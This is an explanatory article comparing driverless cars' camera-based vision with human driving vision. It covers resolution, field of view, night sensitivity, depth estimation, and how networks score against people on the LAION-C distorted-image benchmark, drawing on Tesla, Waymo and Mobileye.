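# Computer Vision and Human Vision for Driving: How They Compare and Where They Differ

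## What would it mean for a car's vision to match a driver's?

Computer vision is software that extracts information from camera images. In an automated car, it finds the road, other vehicles and pedestrians, as human drivers do with their eyes and brains. Most computer vision today relies on neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on many numerical weights that developers adjust using example data. These networks form the core of the car's perception system, which turns sensor signals into a description of the car's surroundings.

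Driverless cars already run commercially in several American cities. Lambert (2026), in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*, reports that Waymo, Google's sister company, had covered 271.3 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026. Tesla's driverless cars covered 438,000 miles in Austin, Texas, in one week that October. Waymo's cars use cameras together with radar, which measures distance and speed from reflected radio waves, and lidar, which measures distance from reflected laser light. Tesla's cars are camera-only, meaning the driving software senses the road without radar or lidar. Supporters of that design often argue that people drive with their eyes alone.

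### What driving demands of vision

BSI (2023), the British standards body, describes the work as "detecting, recognizing, and classifying objects and events" and then responding to them. A finer division gives five tasks:

- finding objects, at the edges of the scene as well as straight ahead;
- classifying them, since a cyclist, a pedestrian and a traffic cone call for different treatment;
- judging distance and speed, for example before merging or changing lanes;
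- reading signs and signals, including the hand signals of a police officer at a crash;
- anticipating what other road users will do.

*Visual Impairment and Driving in Older Adults* (Xu, Ehrlich and De Lott, 2026) describes several separate abilities that people use for these tasks. Drivers use central vision to read signs and peripheral vision to notice a car approaching from the side. Contrast sensitivity, the ability to tell an object from a background of nearly the same brightness, matters most at night and in bad weather. Depth perception helps a driver keep a safe following distance.

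Even among humans, good vision for driving involves several abilities, and a driver can be strong in one and weak in another. Most licensing authorities rely on acuity, the sharpness of sight on a high-contrast letter chart, and ask for roughly 20/40. Yet acuity predicts crashes rather poorly. In a study by Xu and colleagues of older drivers, many with eye disease, those with impaired contrast sensitivity had at-fault crashes and near-crashes at close to 2.7 times the rate of the others. Only three people in the study had impaired acuity.

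### From light to action in a driver

According to the National Eye Institute's *How the Eyes Work*, vision begins when the cornea and lens focus light on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Photoreceptor cells there turn the light into electrical signals, which travel along the optic nerve to the brain.

Only the fovea, the small central part of the retina, sees fine detail. It makes up 1% or less of the retina's surface but accounts for about half of the visual cortex, according to Vater, Wolfe and Rosenholtz (2022) in *Peripheral vision in real-world tasks*. A driver therefore has to keep choosing where to look. *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex* gives the rate in natural viewing as one eye movement every 200 to 250 milliseconds. At 50 km/h, a car travels about three metres between these movements.

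Away from the fovea, objects close together become hard to identify, an effect called crowding. Peripheral vision is still good enough to steer by, and it guides where the eyes jump next. Attention can also move while the eyes stay still. According to *Context-dependent modulation of spatial attention*, experienced drivers probably develop an "attention set", a readiness for the hazards that a road tends to produce. They can notice hazards some way from where they are looking.

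The brain recognizes objects along the ventral stream, a chain of areas running from the primary visual cortex to the inferior temporal cortex. Activity in the inferior temporal cortex reflects what an object is and changes little with the object's position, size, pose or background. For a plain object in full view, most of the processing takes about a tenth of a second. *Beyond core object recognition* used recordings of the brain's magnetic fields to identify which object a person was viewing. When the object was fully visible, this became possible 79 milliseconds after it appeared and was most accurate at 140 milliseconds. Partly hidden objects were harder to recognize and also required recurrent processing, in which signals loop back among visual areas instead of passing through once.

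The driver also has to predict what will happen next. According to *Gaze Strategies in Driving*, the view of the road ahead gives advance information for steering and choosing a speed, and memory adds more on a familiar route. Drivers also use other road users' movements, for example estimating from a pedestrian's pace and direction whether their paths will cross. The brain then turns the judgement into movements of the hands and feet. Perception-response time is the interval between a hazard becoming visible and the start of braking or steering. Throughout, the sense of balance also registers the car's motion, and hearing can pick up a siren that is still out of sight.

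### From light to action in a car

Like an eye, a car's camera uses a lens to focus light onto light-sensitive cells. The cells form a grid on a chip called an image sensor, which turns the light at each cell into numbers. The software receives each picture as a grid of numbers, and the camera sends a new one many times a second. The 29 cameras on Waymo's Jaguar I-PACE cars cover the full circle around the vehicle at once, whereas a driver has to look in one direction after another.

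A neural network then processes the numbers in layers. Each layer computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and applies a simple operation to them, such as replacing negative results with zero. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger patterns such as wheels or legs. The network outputs the type and position of each object it detects, usually with a confidence score.

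Next the software predicts several possible paths for each road user, with different assumptions for cyclists than for cars. It uses these predictions to plan the car's own path, speed and lane, then sends the plan to the steering and brakes.

Actual systems are less linear than this. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes two networks that run in parallel. The faster one combines camera, lidar and radar signals into one account of the scene, a process called sensor fusion. The slower one is a vision-language model, a neural network trained on images and text that can answer questions about a picture. It supplies hints about rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside lanes that are physically clear. A third component uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and propose paths for the car, and separate software checks each path before the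 car follows it. Waymo considers vision-language models too slow for split-second control. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, says that "milliseconds really matter" when, for example, an object appears from behind a parked car.

Engineers of early automated cars built separate modules to find pedestrians, track cars and read traffic lights, and programmers decided what to record about each object. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls this arrangement "modular spaghetti" that nobody can maintain at scale, and the industry has moved to a few large networks. Many developers now train these networks "end-to-end", which *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) defines as tuning the whole system, from input to output, towards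 one final goal, either a driving action or a planned path. Detecting objects and predicting their motion can remain as side tasks that help the network learn, as in *Perception in Plan* (2025).

The system's design affects how a car can be compared with a person. If the system produces a list of objects, engineers can check the list against what was on the road. If a network goes straight from pixels to steering, they have little to judge except the driving.

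### How a network learns from labelled images

A new network has arbitrary weights, and its outputs are useless. In supervised learning, the most common remedy, people collect a large set of images and label what each one shows: "pedestrian", "cyclist", "traffic cone", often with a box drawn around the object. The network produces an output for every image. A formula, the loss, measures how far the outputs are from the labels, and the training software nudges each weight in the direction that makes the loss smaller. In symbols, the loss is

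L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

θ stands for all the weights, N for the number of examples, xᵢ for one image and yᵢ for its label. The network's output for that image is f(xᵢ; θ), and ℓ is the error on that example. For classification, ℓ is usually the cross-entropy, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the network gives "pedestrian" a probability of 20% for a picture of a pedestrian, the loss is 1.61. If training raises the probability to 90%, the loss falls to 0.11. After many rounds of training, developers test the network on images they kept out of the training set.

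The same formula can train a system to drive. *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues, 2026) describes behaviour cloning, in which xᵢ is a situation on the road and yᵢ is what an expert driver did with the steering, throttle and brake. In an end-to-end system, the error signal runs back from the driving decision to the parts that process the images, so those parts learn to keep the details useful for driving.

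People no longer supply all the labels. Waymo uses software to label recordings from its cars, retrains its networks on them and checks the results in simulation. It also uses reinforcement learning, in which the software drives in a simulator and receives rewards or penalties for what it does.

Nothing in the formula refers to how people see. Training lowers the loss using whichever image features help, so a network can become very accurate while relying on cues that no person would use. The best-known symptom is adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has deliberately altered, often imperceptibly, so that a network gets them wrong.

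### Driver assistance and driverless operation

How well a car must see depends partly on whether a person is also watching the road. In driver assistance, automation steers and brakes, but a person must watch the road and stay responsible. In driverless operation, the automation drives and nobody has to watch or take over.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) divides driving automation into levels from 0 to 5 according to the roles of the person and the system. The levels depend on these roles rather than what the person actually does, so someone who stops watching the road with adaptive cruise control on is still the driver. The scheme excludes automatic emergency braking because it acts only briefly. NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, sums up Level 2 as "You Drive, You Monitor" and Levels 4 and 5 as "System Drives,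 You Ride".

Tesla has both driver-assistance and driverless cars. Its *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, which customers can use in their own cars, is a Level 2 system, and the owner's manual reads, "You are driving Model S at all times." Tesla's cars in Austin that have no safety monitor are driverless. Waymo runs Level 4 cars, which operate without a human driver within mapped areas, as TechSpot reported in August 2026. An attentive driver can make up for an object that a Level 2 system misses, but in a Waymo car only other software can do that, such as the car's independent backup collision avoidance system.

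### Four meanings of "match"

A pedestrian at dusk is half hidden by a parked van and about to step into the road. A car's vision could match a driver's here in four ways, and success in one does not guarantee success in the others.

One way a car's vision could match a driver's is by sensing as much as the eye does. The camera would have to capture a pedestrian, for example, with enough detail to show a head and shoulder and enough sensitivity to separate a dark coat from a dark street. This depends on the lenses and image sensors, before any recognition takes place. People apply this standard when they ask whether a car's cameras can see as much as a driver's eyes, and when they argue over whether cameras are enough without radar or lidar.

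Matching a driver's vision might mean recognising objects as accurately as people do. A car's image can hold all the detail a driver would need, and its network can still mistake a person's visible shoulder for part of the van, perhaps because its training images mostly showed whole people in daylight. That car meets the sensing standard but not this one. Researchers can test whether neural networks recognise objects as well as people do by showing both the same pictures and counting the correct answers.

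Even with equal scores, a car and a driver may make different mistakes. Suppose a driver and a network each miss the pedestrian in 5 out of 100 such scenes. If they miss the same five, a driver supervising the car adds no protection in those scenes, but if they miss entirely different ones, at least one of them detects the pedestrian every time. If their errors are unrelated, both would miss in about one scene in 400. Error consistency measures whether two observers fail on the same images more often than chance predicts. Different mistakes are useful when the two work together, but the network may fail in a scene that any driver would find easy, where the supervisor has no reason to expect trouble. Comparisons of adversarial examples with visual illusions, stimuli that make people reliably see something other than what is there, should also be judged by whether networks and people make the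 same mistakes.

Finally, the car might drive as safely as people. It could detect the pedestrian later than an alert driver would and still stop in time because it was passing the van more slowly. A human driver might have been looking in the mirror. A car can also recognise the pedestrian at once but drive less safely because it wrongly predicts that the person will wait. Image tests cannot show how safely a car drives. Judging that, and so how far to trust the car, takes crash records over many miles and a close look at what drivers fail to see and what automated cars get wrong.

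## Can a car's cameras see as much as a driver's eyes?

Engineers can compare the eye and the camera as instruments, leaving aside what a brain or a neural network makes of the signal afterwards. At the University of Michigan, Schoettle (2017), in *Sensor Fusion*, graded human drivers and each type of car sensor as good, fair or poor on a list of abilities. These were the grades for drivers and cameras:

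| Ability | Human driver | Camera |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting objects | Good | Fair |
| Classifying objects | Good | Good |
| Estimating distance | Fair | Fair |
| Detecting edges | Good | Good |
| Tracking lanes | Good | Good |
| Visibility range | Good | Fair |
| Bad weather | Fair | Poor |
| Darkness | Poor | Fair |

Schoettle rated cameras above human eyes only for seeing in the dark. Cameras have improved since then. A single car camera had a realistic working range of about 150 metres in 2017, while Electrek's *Tesla hints at new camera upgrade* puts the range of Tesla's newer cameras above 300 metres.

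### Fine detail

Pixels per degree, the number of image points that cover one degree of the visual field, is a common scale for comparing eyes and cameras. A thumb held at arm's length covers about two degrees.

Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk (2025), in *Resolution limit of the eye*, measured the human limit with a 4K monitor on a motorised rail. Moving the monitor away from the viewer packs more pixels into each degree of view, so the researchers could change the resolution smoothly without altering the picture. In each trial, a volunteer saw two brief displays and had to say which one contained fine stripes. When looking straight at the stripes, the 18 volunteers could detect them up to an average of 94 pixels per degree, and the best reached about 120. The limit fell to about 41 at 10 degrees from the centre of gaze, and the median was 22 at 20 degrees.

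The 20/20 line on an eye chart corresponds to a lower figure, 60 pixels per degree, because each stroke of a letter covers a sixtieth of a degree. Young people with healthy eyes usually do better than that, and the volunteers had a mean age of 25.5. Their task was also easy, since they only had to notice, not identify, stripes with almost the maximum contrast on a screen about as bright as an office monitor. A driver looking for a dark coat on a dull afternoon will resolve far less than 94 pixels per degree.

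The front camera in Mobileye's *Enhanced Computer Vision for More-Advanced Driver Assistance* (2022) has 8 megapixels and a 120-degree view. Mobileye supplies driver-assistance systems to carmakers. An 8-megapixel image is typically 3,840 pixels wide, so the average is

3,840 pixels / 120 degrees = 32 pixels per degree.

That is close to the 30 pixels per degree that correspond to 20/40 vision. Now put a pedestrian 1.7 metres tall at a distance of 200 metres. The person's height covers arctan(1.7 / 200), or about 0.49 degrees. Multiplying by the pixels per degree gives the number of image points from head to foot:

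| Viewer | Pixels per degree | Pedestrian's height in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Eye, looking straight at the pedestrian | 94 | 46 |
| Eye, looking 10 degrees away | 41 | 20 |
| Eye, looking 20 degrees away | 22 | 11 |
| 3,840-pixel camera, 120-degree lens | 32 | 16 |
| 3,840-pixel camera, 30-degree lens | 128 | 62 |

When a driver looks directly at the pedestrian, the eye sees much more detail than the wide camera. The eye's resolution drops to the camera's about 15 degrees from the centre of gaze, and beyond that the camera sees more detail. A 30-degree lens on the same sensor captures more detail than the eye does even at the centre of gaze, but it covers only a quarter of the wide camera's view.

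The choice of lens also explains why a large increase in pixels can add little sharpness. Mobileye's earlier cameras had 1.7 megapixels and a 52-degree view. If their images had the same shape as the new ones, they were about 1,740 pixels wide and gave 33 pixels per degree, much the same as the new camera, and nearly all of the extra pixels cover a wider view. Mobileye says the higher resolution lets the new camera spot red lights from farther away. That could still be true, because wide-angle lenses often put more pixels per degree in the middle of the picture.

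Tesla's current cameras produce images of 2,896 by 1,876 pixels, about 5 megapixels, up from 1.2 megapixels in the previous generation, according to Electrek. Such a sensor would give 58 pixels per degree behind a 50-degree lens, which is nearly 20/20 vision, and 24 pixels per degree behind a 120-degree lens. Tesla also went from three front cameras to two, and software now crops the picture where a telephoto lens used to magnify it. Cropping adds no detail, so it can replace the old lens only because the new sensor has 2.3 times as many pixels across. Electrek also reports that Tesla's software already refers to a newer sensor, whose specifications are unknown. Tesla is keeping its present computer for now, which its chief executive, Elon Musk, considers sufficient for superhuman driving, according to *Musk Says Tesla's AI5 Chip Is for Optimus, Not Your Car* (Faisal, 2026).

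Waymo (2026) announced that the main camera sensor in its newest cars has 17 megapixels. If the sensor is widescreen, it is about 5,500 pixels across, and a 60-degree lens would give it 92 pixels per degree, almost the same as the fovea. Six such cameras could cover the full circle. Waymo did not announce the lens angles, so the actual number of pixels per degree could be higher or lower.

### Why pixel counts flatter the camera

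A camera's pixel count sets an upper limit on the detail it can resolve. The lens blurs fine detail, especially towards the edges of a wide view. Most sensors measure only one colour at each pixel, and software estimates the other two from neighbouring pixels. Stripes exactly one pixel wide can disappear if they fall halfway between pixels. Noise hides faint detail in dim light, and compression discards some of what remains. Many neural networks work on a smaller copy of the image to save time. Halving the width of the 3,840-pixel picture leaves 16 pixels per degree, equivalent to 20/75 vision.

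Movement blurs the picture further. If a car turns at 10 degrees per second and the camera's exposure lasts a hundredth of a second, the scene shifts by a tenth of a degree during the exposure. That smears each point over about 3 pixels with the 120-degree lens and 13 with the 30-degree lens, so the 30-degree lens loses much of its advantage in a bend. A driver's eyes reduce this blur by turning to follow a moving object, which keeps its image nearly still on the fovea.

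The eye sees less colour detail away from the centre of gaze, while a camera's colour detail does not depend on where anyone is looking. Ashraf and colleagues measured the eye's limit for red-green stripes at 89 pixels per degree at the centre of gaze, almost as high as for black and white. At 10 degrees from the centre, the limit was 4.9 times lower, or about 18.

### What licensing authorities ask for

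Many American states license drivers whose eyesight is worse than the usual 20/40 standard, often with restrictions. EyeWiki's *Driving Restrictions per State*, a table kept by American ophthalmologists, lists the lowest acceptable acuity as 20/40 in California, 20/60 in Georgia, 20/100 in Pennsylvania and 20/120 in South Carolina. Pennsylvania limits drivers between 20/70 and 20/100 to daylight. An acuity of 20/70 is equivalent to about 17 pixels per degree, and 20/120 to 10. A driver at the South Carolina limit would see the pedestrian at 200 metres with the equivalent of 5 pixels from head to foot.

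Britain requires drivers to have the equivalent of 20/40 vision with both eyes and to read a number plate at 20 metres. According to *Prevalence of Reduced Vision among UK Elderly Drivers*, the letters are 79 millimetres high and 50 wide. At 20 metres, the 32-pixel-per-degree camera captures each letter in a grid about 7 pixels high and 5 wide, roughly the size of a character on an old dot-matrix display. The camera could probably pass the number plate test, but only narrowly.

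Cameras with enough pixels to pass the eyesight test for a driving licence have been on sale for several years. The test is as weak for a car as it is for a person, because the chart is well lit and nothing on it moves.

### Field of view

A normal visual field is about 160 degrees wide and 130 degrees high, according to Xu and colleagues. Some American states have no visual field rule for drivers, while others require a width of 140 degrees. Both eyes together cover 120 degrees of the field, according to Schoettle, and stereoscopic depth is available in that part. Drivers can see more by turning their heads and checking mirrors, but the pillars beside the windscreen still block part of the view.

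A car needs several cameras to see all the way around. In 2017 a typical car camera had a field of view of 45 to 90 degrees; the Mobileye camera covers 120 degrees. Waymo's latest cars have 13 cameras, down from 29 in the previous generation, because each sensor has more pixels, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*.

Matching the eye's best resolution across the full human field of view would be wasteful. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* (2011) estimated that it would take a sensor of about 14,400 by 24,000 pixels, or 346 megapixels. The eye needs far less because only the fovea sees in sharp detail, whereas a car's cameras cover every direction in coarser detail.

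Cameras are at a disadvantage because they are fixed in place, whereas a driver can lean forward to look past an obstruction. Schoettle notes that people can sometimes see traffic through the windows of the next car. A solid van blocks the view of both a camera and an eye in the same position. Mounting cameras at several points around the car helps, since one may have a clear view where another is blocked.

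### Bright and dark in one scene

Dynamic range is the span between the darkest and brightest things an eye or sensor can register in one scene. Engineers express it in decibels, with 20 decibels for each factor of ten in brightness. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* gives the eye's range at any one moment as about 3.7 factors of ten, or 74 decibels. A range from 0.2 to 1,000 candelas per square metre, a ratio of 5,000 to 1, is one example. Electrek lists about 110 decibels for Tesla's older cameras and more than 120 for the current ones, though its identification of the current sensor is partly an estimate. At 120 decibels, the ratio is a million to one, 200 times the eye's.

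The two numbers are measured differently, so the gap between them is less exact than it looks. The eye's number describes what a person can see, while a sensor's usually describes the chip alone, with the faintest signal above its noise as the lower limit. With a lens in front, light from an oncoming headlight spills over the dark parts of the picture and shrinks the usable range. The same thing happens inside the eye and gets worse with age.

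*Assessing visual performance during intense luminance changes in virtual reality* reports that the eye, given time to adapt, works over about 14 factors of ten of brightness. Brightness within an ordinary scene varies by only about two factors of ten, well within the range of both the eye and a modern camera. Driving into a tunnel on a sunny day can change the light by three factors of ten, about as much as a single photoreceptor can handle without adapting. Some adaptation takes a few hundred milliseconds, and the rest takes seconds or minutes. At 100 km/h, a car travels 14 metres in half a second, and in that time the driver may miss a dark object just inside the entrance. A camera with enough range can record the road outside and the tunnel's interior in a single picture.

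Waymo says its new cameras can pick out details in deep shadow while an oncoming car's high beams shine straight into the lenses. It does not publish a dynamic range figure in decibels with the claim.

### Seeing with little light

After enough time in the dark, human eyes can detect single photons, the smallest units of light, but headlights, street lamps and the dashboard usually keep drivers' eyes from adapting fully. Schoettle estimates that a driver can see a pedestrian from 1,000 metres or more by day and from about 75 metres under typical American low beams. A driver who reacts in 1.6 seconds can stop within 75 metres from 85 km/h on a dry road. On a wet road, with a reaction time of 2.5 seconds, the driver can do so only from 60 km/h or less.

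At night, a camera has plenty of pixels but runs short of light and contrast. At 75 metres, the pedestrian is still 42 pixels tall in the 120-degree camera. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that should collect 100 will typically be off by about 10, the square root of 100. Suppose dark tarmac sends 100 photons to each pixel and a grey kitten on it sends 110. In a single pixel, the difference is no bigger than the random error. Averaging over 25 pixels cuts the error to about 2, and the kitten stands out. With a tenth of the light, the same certainty takes 250 pixels. A kitten 20 centimetres long and 15 high covers only about 110 pixels at 30 metres, so the software would have to combine three frames while the car and probably the kitten are moving.

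Tesla's driverless service in Austin stops at night. In October 2026 the company moved closing time from 10 to 11 p.m., and Musk explained that the main remaining problem was avoiding "grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Lambert (2026), in *Musk explains why Tesla Robotaxi is not running at night*, calls low light and low contrast the textbook weakness of cameras. According to the manual for Tesla's Cybercab, unlit or poorly lit roads limit what the car's cameras can provide. Musk answered that cameras can see well in the dark once AI analyses the photon counts, as reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026).

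A network that works on the camera sensor's raw counts can average over pixels and frames, and it can use signals that ordinary image processing throws away. But it cannot recover a difference that is not in the light. If a kitten and the tarmac reflect the same amount of light, the car has to rely on a shadow, a reflection from the kitten's eyes or more light from the headlights.

The closing time does not show that Tesla's cameras see worse at night than people do. A grey kitten is hard for drivers to see at night too, and a company running driverless cars may hold them to a stricter standard than people hold themselves. Lambert also notes that the service ran until midnight when it opened in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars, so the hours depend on more than the cameras.

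Camera designers trade resolution and colour against sensitivity in low light. On a chip of a given size, more pixels mean fewer photons for each, and colour filters block some of the light. Electrek reports that Tesla's older sensors had one red filter and three clear ones in every group of four pixels, while the current ones have one red, two green and one blue. The new arrangement distinguishes the colours of signs and signals better, but lets in less light per pixel of the same size. Waymo claims better low-light sensitivity than other car cameras but gives no figure. Automotive Dive reports a range of 500 metres in darkness for Waymo's sixth-generation system, but that is for cameras, lidar and radar together, so the cameras alone may not see that far.

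### Motion

A video camera running at 30 frames a second, a common rate, takes a picture every 33 milliseconds, in which time a car at 100 km/h travels 0.9 metres. That interval is short compared with the time a person needs to recognise something. Exposure time is a bigger problem, because long exposures blur moving objects and short ones collect too little light at night. LED traffic lights and signs also flicker too fast for people to notice, so a camera using a very short exposure may capture them while they are off. Sensor makers now build in ways to suppress this flicker.

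Each pixel in an event camera works independently and sends a signal within microseconds when the brightness there changes by a set amount, so the camera doesn't record frames. A pedestrian stepping out from behind a van produces signals at the edges of the body at once, with almost no blur, and the camera handles bright and dark areas of the scene separately. A still scene produces almost no signals, and the signals carry little or no colour, so developers usually pair an event camera with an ordinary one. Many cells in the retina also respond mainly to change. Waymo does not list event cameras among the sensors on its current cars.

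### Judging distance from pictures

A brain or a neural network has to infer distance from a flat image, and the main cues are the same for both.

One cue is the difference between two viewpoints. The two eyes, or two cameras, see an object from slightly different directions, and the angle between the two lines of sight is roughly α = B/Z, where B is the gap between the viewpoints and Z the distance. A small error δα in measuring that angle causes an error in distance of about

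δZ ≈ Z² δα / B.

The error in stereo vision's distance estimates grows with the square of the distance. If two cameras with 32 pixels per degree are 30 centimetres apart and the software matches their pictures to within a quarter of a pixel, the estimate is off by about 1 metre at 50 metres, 4.5 metres at 100 metres and 18 metres at 200 metres. Schoettle gave pairs of cameras a realistic range of 100 metres or less, shorter than that of a single camera. Human eyes are only about 6.5 centimetres apart. If a driver can detect a difference of 20 seconds of arc, which is reasonable for ordinary good sight, the error at 100 metres is 15 metres. Stereo vision is useful for parking, but it gives a driver little help at motorway distances. Most states in the EyeWiki table accept drivers who can see with only one eye.

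The car's own movement also provides a second viewpoint for judging distance, because nearby objects move across the picture faster than distant ones as the car advances. This works well to the sides but poorly straight ahead, where objects hardly shift. While the car travels 10 metres, a post 100 metres ahead and 1 metre to the side of its path moves only about 2 pixels in the 32-pixel-per-degree camera. A pedestrian who takes a step in that time moves much more, and the software has to work out how much of that shift came from the car and how much from the person.

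Known size is another cue. If a person is 1.7 metres tall and 31 pixels high in the picture, simple geometry gives a distance of about 100 metres. The assumed height serves the same purpose in the calculation as the gap between two cameras in stereo, and because 1.7 metres is longer than any gap that fits behind a windscreen, the result can be more precise. An error of one pixel at 200 metres still shifts the estimate by 13 metres. Assuming the wrong height causes a larger error, since a child 1.2 metres tall at 71 metres looks as tall as an adult at 100 metres.

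The point where an object touches the road can also be used to estimate its distance, since farther objects meet the ground closer to the horizon. For a camera mounted 1.4 metres above the road, an object 100 metres away touches the ground 0.8 degrees below the horizon. If the car's nose tips by a tenth of a degree and the software doesn't correct for it, the estimate can rise to 114 metres.

A driver can sometimes judge when to brake without knowing the distance to another car. An approaching car's image grows, and dividing its current size by its rate of growth gives the time left before contact, whatever the car's distance or true size. With the 32-pixel-per-degree camera, a car 1.9 metres wide is about 35 pixels across at 100 metres. If the gap closes at 20 metres per second, the image widens by less than a quarter of a pixel per frame, but by about 4 pixels over half a second. A system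 that compares frames over that half second can calculate that about 4.5 seconds are left. A person sees the same growth, but less exactly.

Neural networks learn to combine these cues from example pictures with known distances, often measured by lidar on the car that recorded them. Some cars also use lidar in normal driving. Waymo uses short-range lidar to add accurate distances to camera images, because centimetres matter beside a cyclist or an opening car door. A camera-only car has to rely on inferred distances, as a driver does, and Schoettle rated drivers no better than cameras at estimating distance.

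Judging distance from size depends on knowing what the object is. At night, two tail lights 30 centimetres apart on a motorcycle 20 metres ahead cover the same angle as a car's lights, 1.5 metres apart, at 100 metres. A person or a network that mistakes the motorcycle for a car will place it 80 metres too far away, even if the picture is sharp.

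## Do neural networks recognise objects as well as people do?

The best neural networks now match or beat people on photographs of a single object, even when the photographs are badly distorted. People still score higher on short films of traffic, mostly because they are better at following how things move.

According to *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025), people vastly outperformed the best networks on distorted pictures only a few years ago. In 2018 Robert Geirhos and colleagues gave volunteers and networks the same pictures with added noise, blur and other damage, and the networks' accuracy fell much faster than the volunteers'. Training on one kind of damage made a network better than people at that kind but hardly helped with others. Networks also did much worse than usual on ObjectNet, a 2019 collection of photographs of household objects in odd positions, such as a chair lying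 on its back. By 2021 Geirhos's group was reporting that the networks trained on the most images were closing the gap on distorted pictures.

### Why the older tests wore out

These tests measure out-of-distribution recognition, which means recognising objects in images unlike those the network trained on. The distribution of images, P(X), differs between training and testing, but the probability of each label Y given an image, P(Y|X), stays the same. For example, blurring a photograph of a dog doesn't change its correct label. Carmakers care about this because no set of training images contains everything a car will encounter.

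For years the standard test was ImageNet-C, from 2019. It consists of photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, with blur, noise, artificial weather and compression damage added at five strengths. Such damage was new to networks trained only on the clean photographs.

Newer networks often learn from hundreds of millions of images gathered from the web, many of them blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. Li and colleagues searched one such collection, LAION-400M, for the names of the ImageNet-C distortions and easily found examples. On a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ, where a higher score means a bigger difference, ImageNet-C scored about 40 against the web images, and their own new test, LAION-C, scored about 70. A newer network may therefore score well on ImageNet-C only because its training images included similar distortions.

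### A test with unfamiliar distortions

To get pictures that even web-trained networks had not met, Li and colleagues had to invent strange ones. They applied six distortions, each at five strengths, to 4,368 ImageNet photographs, which made about 131,000 test images:

- **Mosaic** replaces each tile of the picture with another small photograph of similar colour.
- **Glitched** shifts blocks of the picture sideways and pulls the colours apart.
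- **Vertical lines** redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes.
- **Geometric shapes** covers it with 150 to 1,000 squares, circles, stars and the like.
- **Stickers** pastes on 100 to 1,200 small patches cut from other photographs.
- **Luminance checkerboard** brightens and darkens alternate squares of a grid.

The photographs fell into 16 classes, including dogs, boats, bottles and tools. The researchers tested 58 models and 19 students with normal or corrected sight. Each student sat in a dark cabin with a chin rest, saw each picture for 2.5 seconds, then had 2 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. Students who scored well earned a small bonus. Each student saw 600 pictures, for a total of 11,400 trials.

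The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five strengths. The last column shows the best result among the models Li and colleagues list. Guessing would score about 6%.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 |
| Glitched | 71.0 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Vertical lines | 43.6 | 55.3 | 58.2 |
| Geometric shapes | 34.3 | 40.4 | 81.0 |
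| Stickers | 29.1 | 35.7 | 53.4 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 53.1 | 63.4 | 98.6 |
| All six | 47.0 | 55.2 | 67.5 |

One network, a large version of EVA-02, beat the average person on all six distortions. ResNet-50, a much older design, managed only 20% overall.

People did best relative to the models when the distortion broke up the whole picture. The best person led by 4.4 points on mosaics and by half a point on glitched pictures, and people beat every model on the strongest vertical lines. These leads are small, and luck alone could easily move one person's score by 3 points, because each student saw only two of the distortions, with 300 pictures of each. Each average comes from about six people.

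The models' leads on shapes and stickers are far too large to be due to chance. The shapes hid 62% to 93% of the object, depending on the strength, and the stickers hid 66% to 92%. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used whatever background was still visible. Some of the best networks had also trained by filling in hidden parts of pictures, which is good practice for this test. Using the background helps in a collection of photographs because objects usually appear in familiar places, such as boats on water. It could be a disadvantage on the road, where a rare object, such as a sofa in the fast lane, is dangerous partly because it is somewhere unusual.

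To test whether much higher accuracy was possible on these pictures, the researchers trained one network further on 336,000 other images with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 25% to 67% on stickers and from 51% to 94% on vertical lines, so the distorted pictures still held plenty of information that neither people nor models had been using. The result also suggests that developers can fix almost any weakness they know about by collecting examples of it. Weaknesses that nobody has thought of are harder to fix, and LAION-C is an attempt to measure how well a network performs on those.

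Li and colleagues also tested two general vision-language models from 2024. GPT-4o scored 54% and Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 50%, both above the average person but below the best one. Their makers have since replaced both models, so the scores only show how such models performed at the time.

### Why a street is harder than a photograph

A LAION-C picture has one main object, and the viewer knows that it belongs to one of 16 classes. A driver has no such list, and the street may hold thirty objects or none that matter. The important one may be small and at the edge of view. LAION-C's only traffic class is cars and trucks, and it has no pedestrians, cyclists or road signs. The test also doesn't allow the answer "nothing there", which is the right answer for most of what a car's cameras record.

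The picture also appeared at the centre of the students' gaze and stayed for 2.5 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 35 metres. Drivers see fine detail only where they are looking.

The test also removes motion and the memory of earlier moments, both of which people normally use to recognise objects. A driver who has just seen a ball roll into the road can guess that the half-hidden shape behind it is probably a child. Scores on distorted photographs are therefore weak evidence of whether people or networks would recognise objects better in traffic, and finding out requires tests on driving tasks.

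### Traffic signs

Recognising traffic signs was the first driving task on which neural networks outperformed people. In the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark of 2011, a combined group of networks classified photographs of signs slightly more accurately than the average volunteer. Signs suit computer vision because they come in a fixed set of designs with strong colours and simple shapes. Each competition image also showed a single sign, already cropped from the street scene, so the networks did not have to find it.

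Theodoridis, Brophy and colleagues (2025) made a more recent comparison in *Evaluating Small Vision-Language Models on Distance-Dependent Traffic Perception*. They chose models with fewer than 4 billion weights because a car's computer has limited memory. A common car computer has 64 gigabytes, while a vision-language model with 78 billion weights needs about 156 gigabytes just to load.

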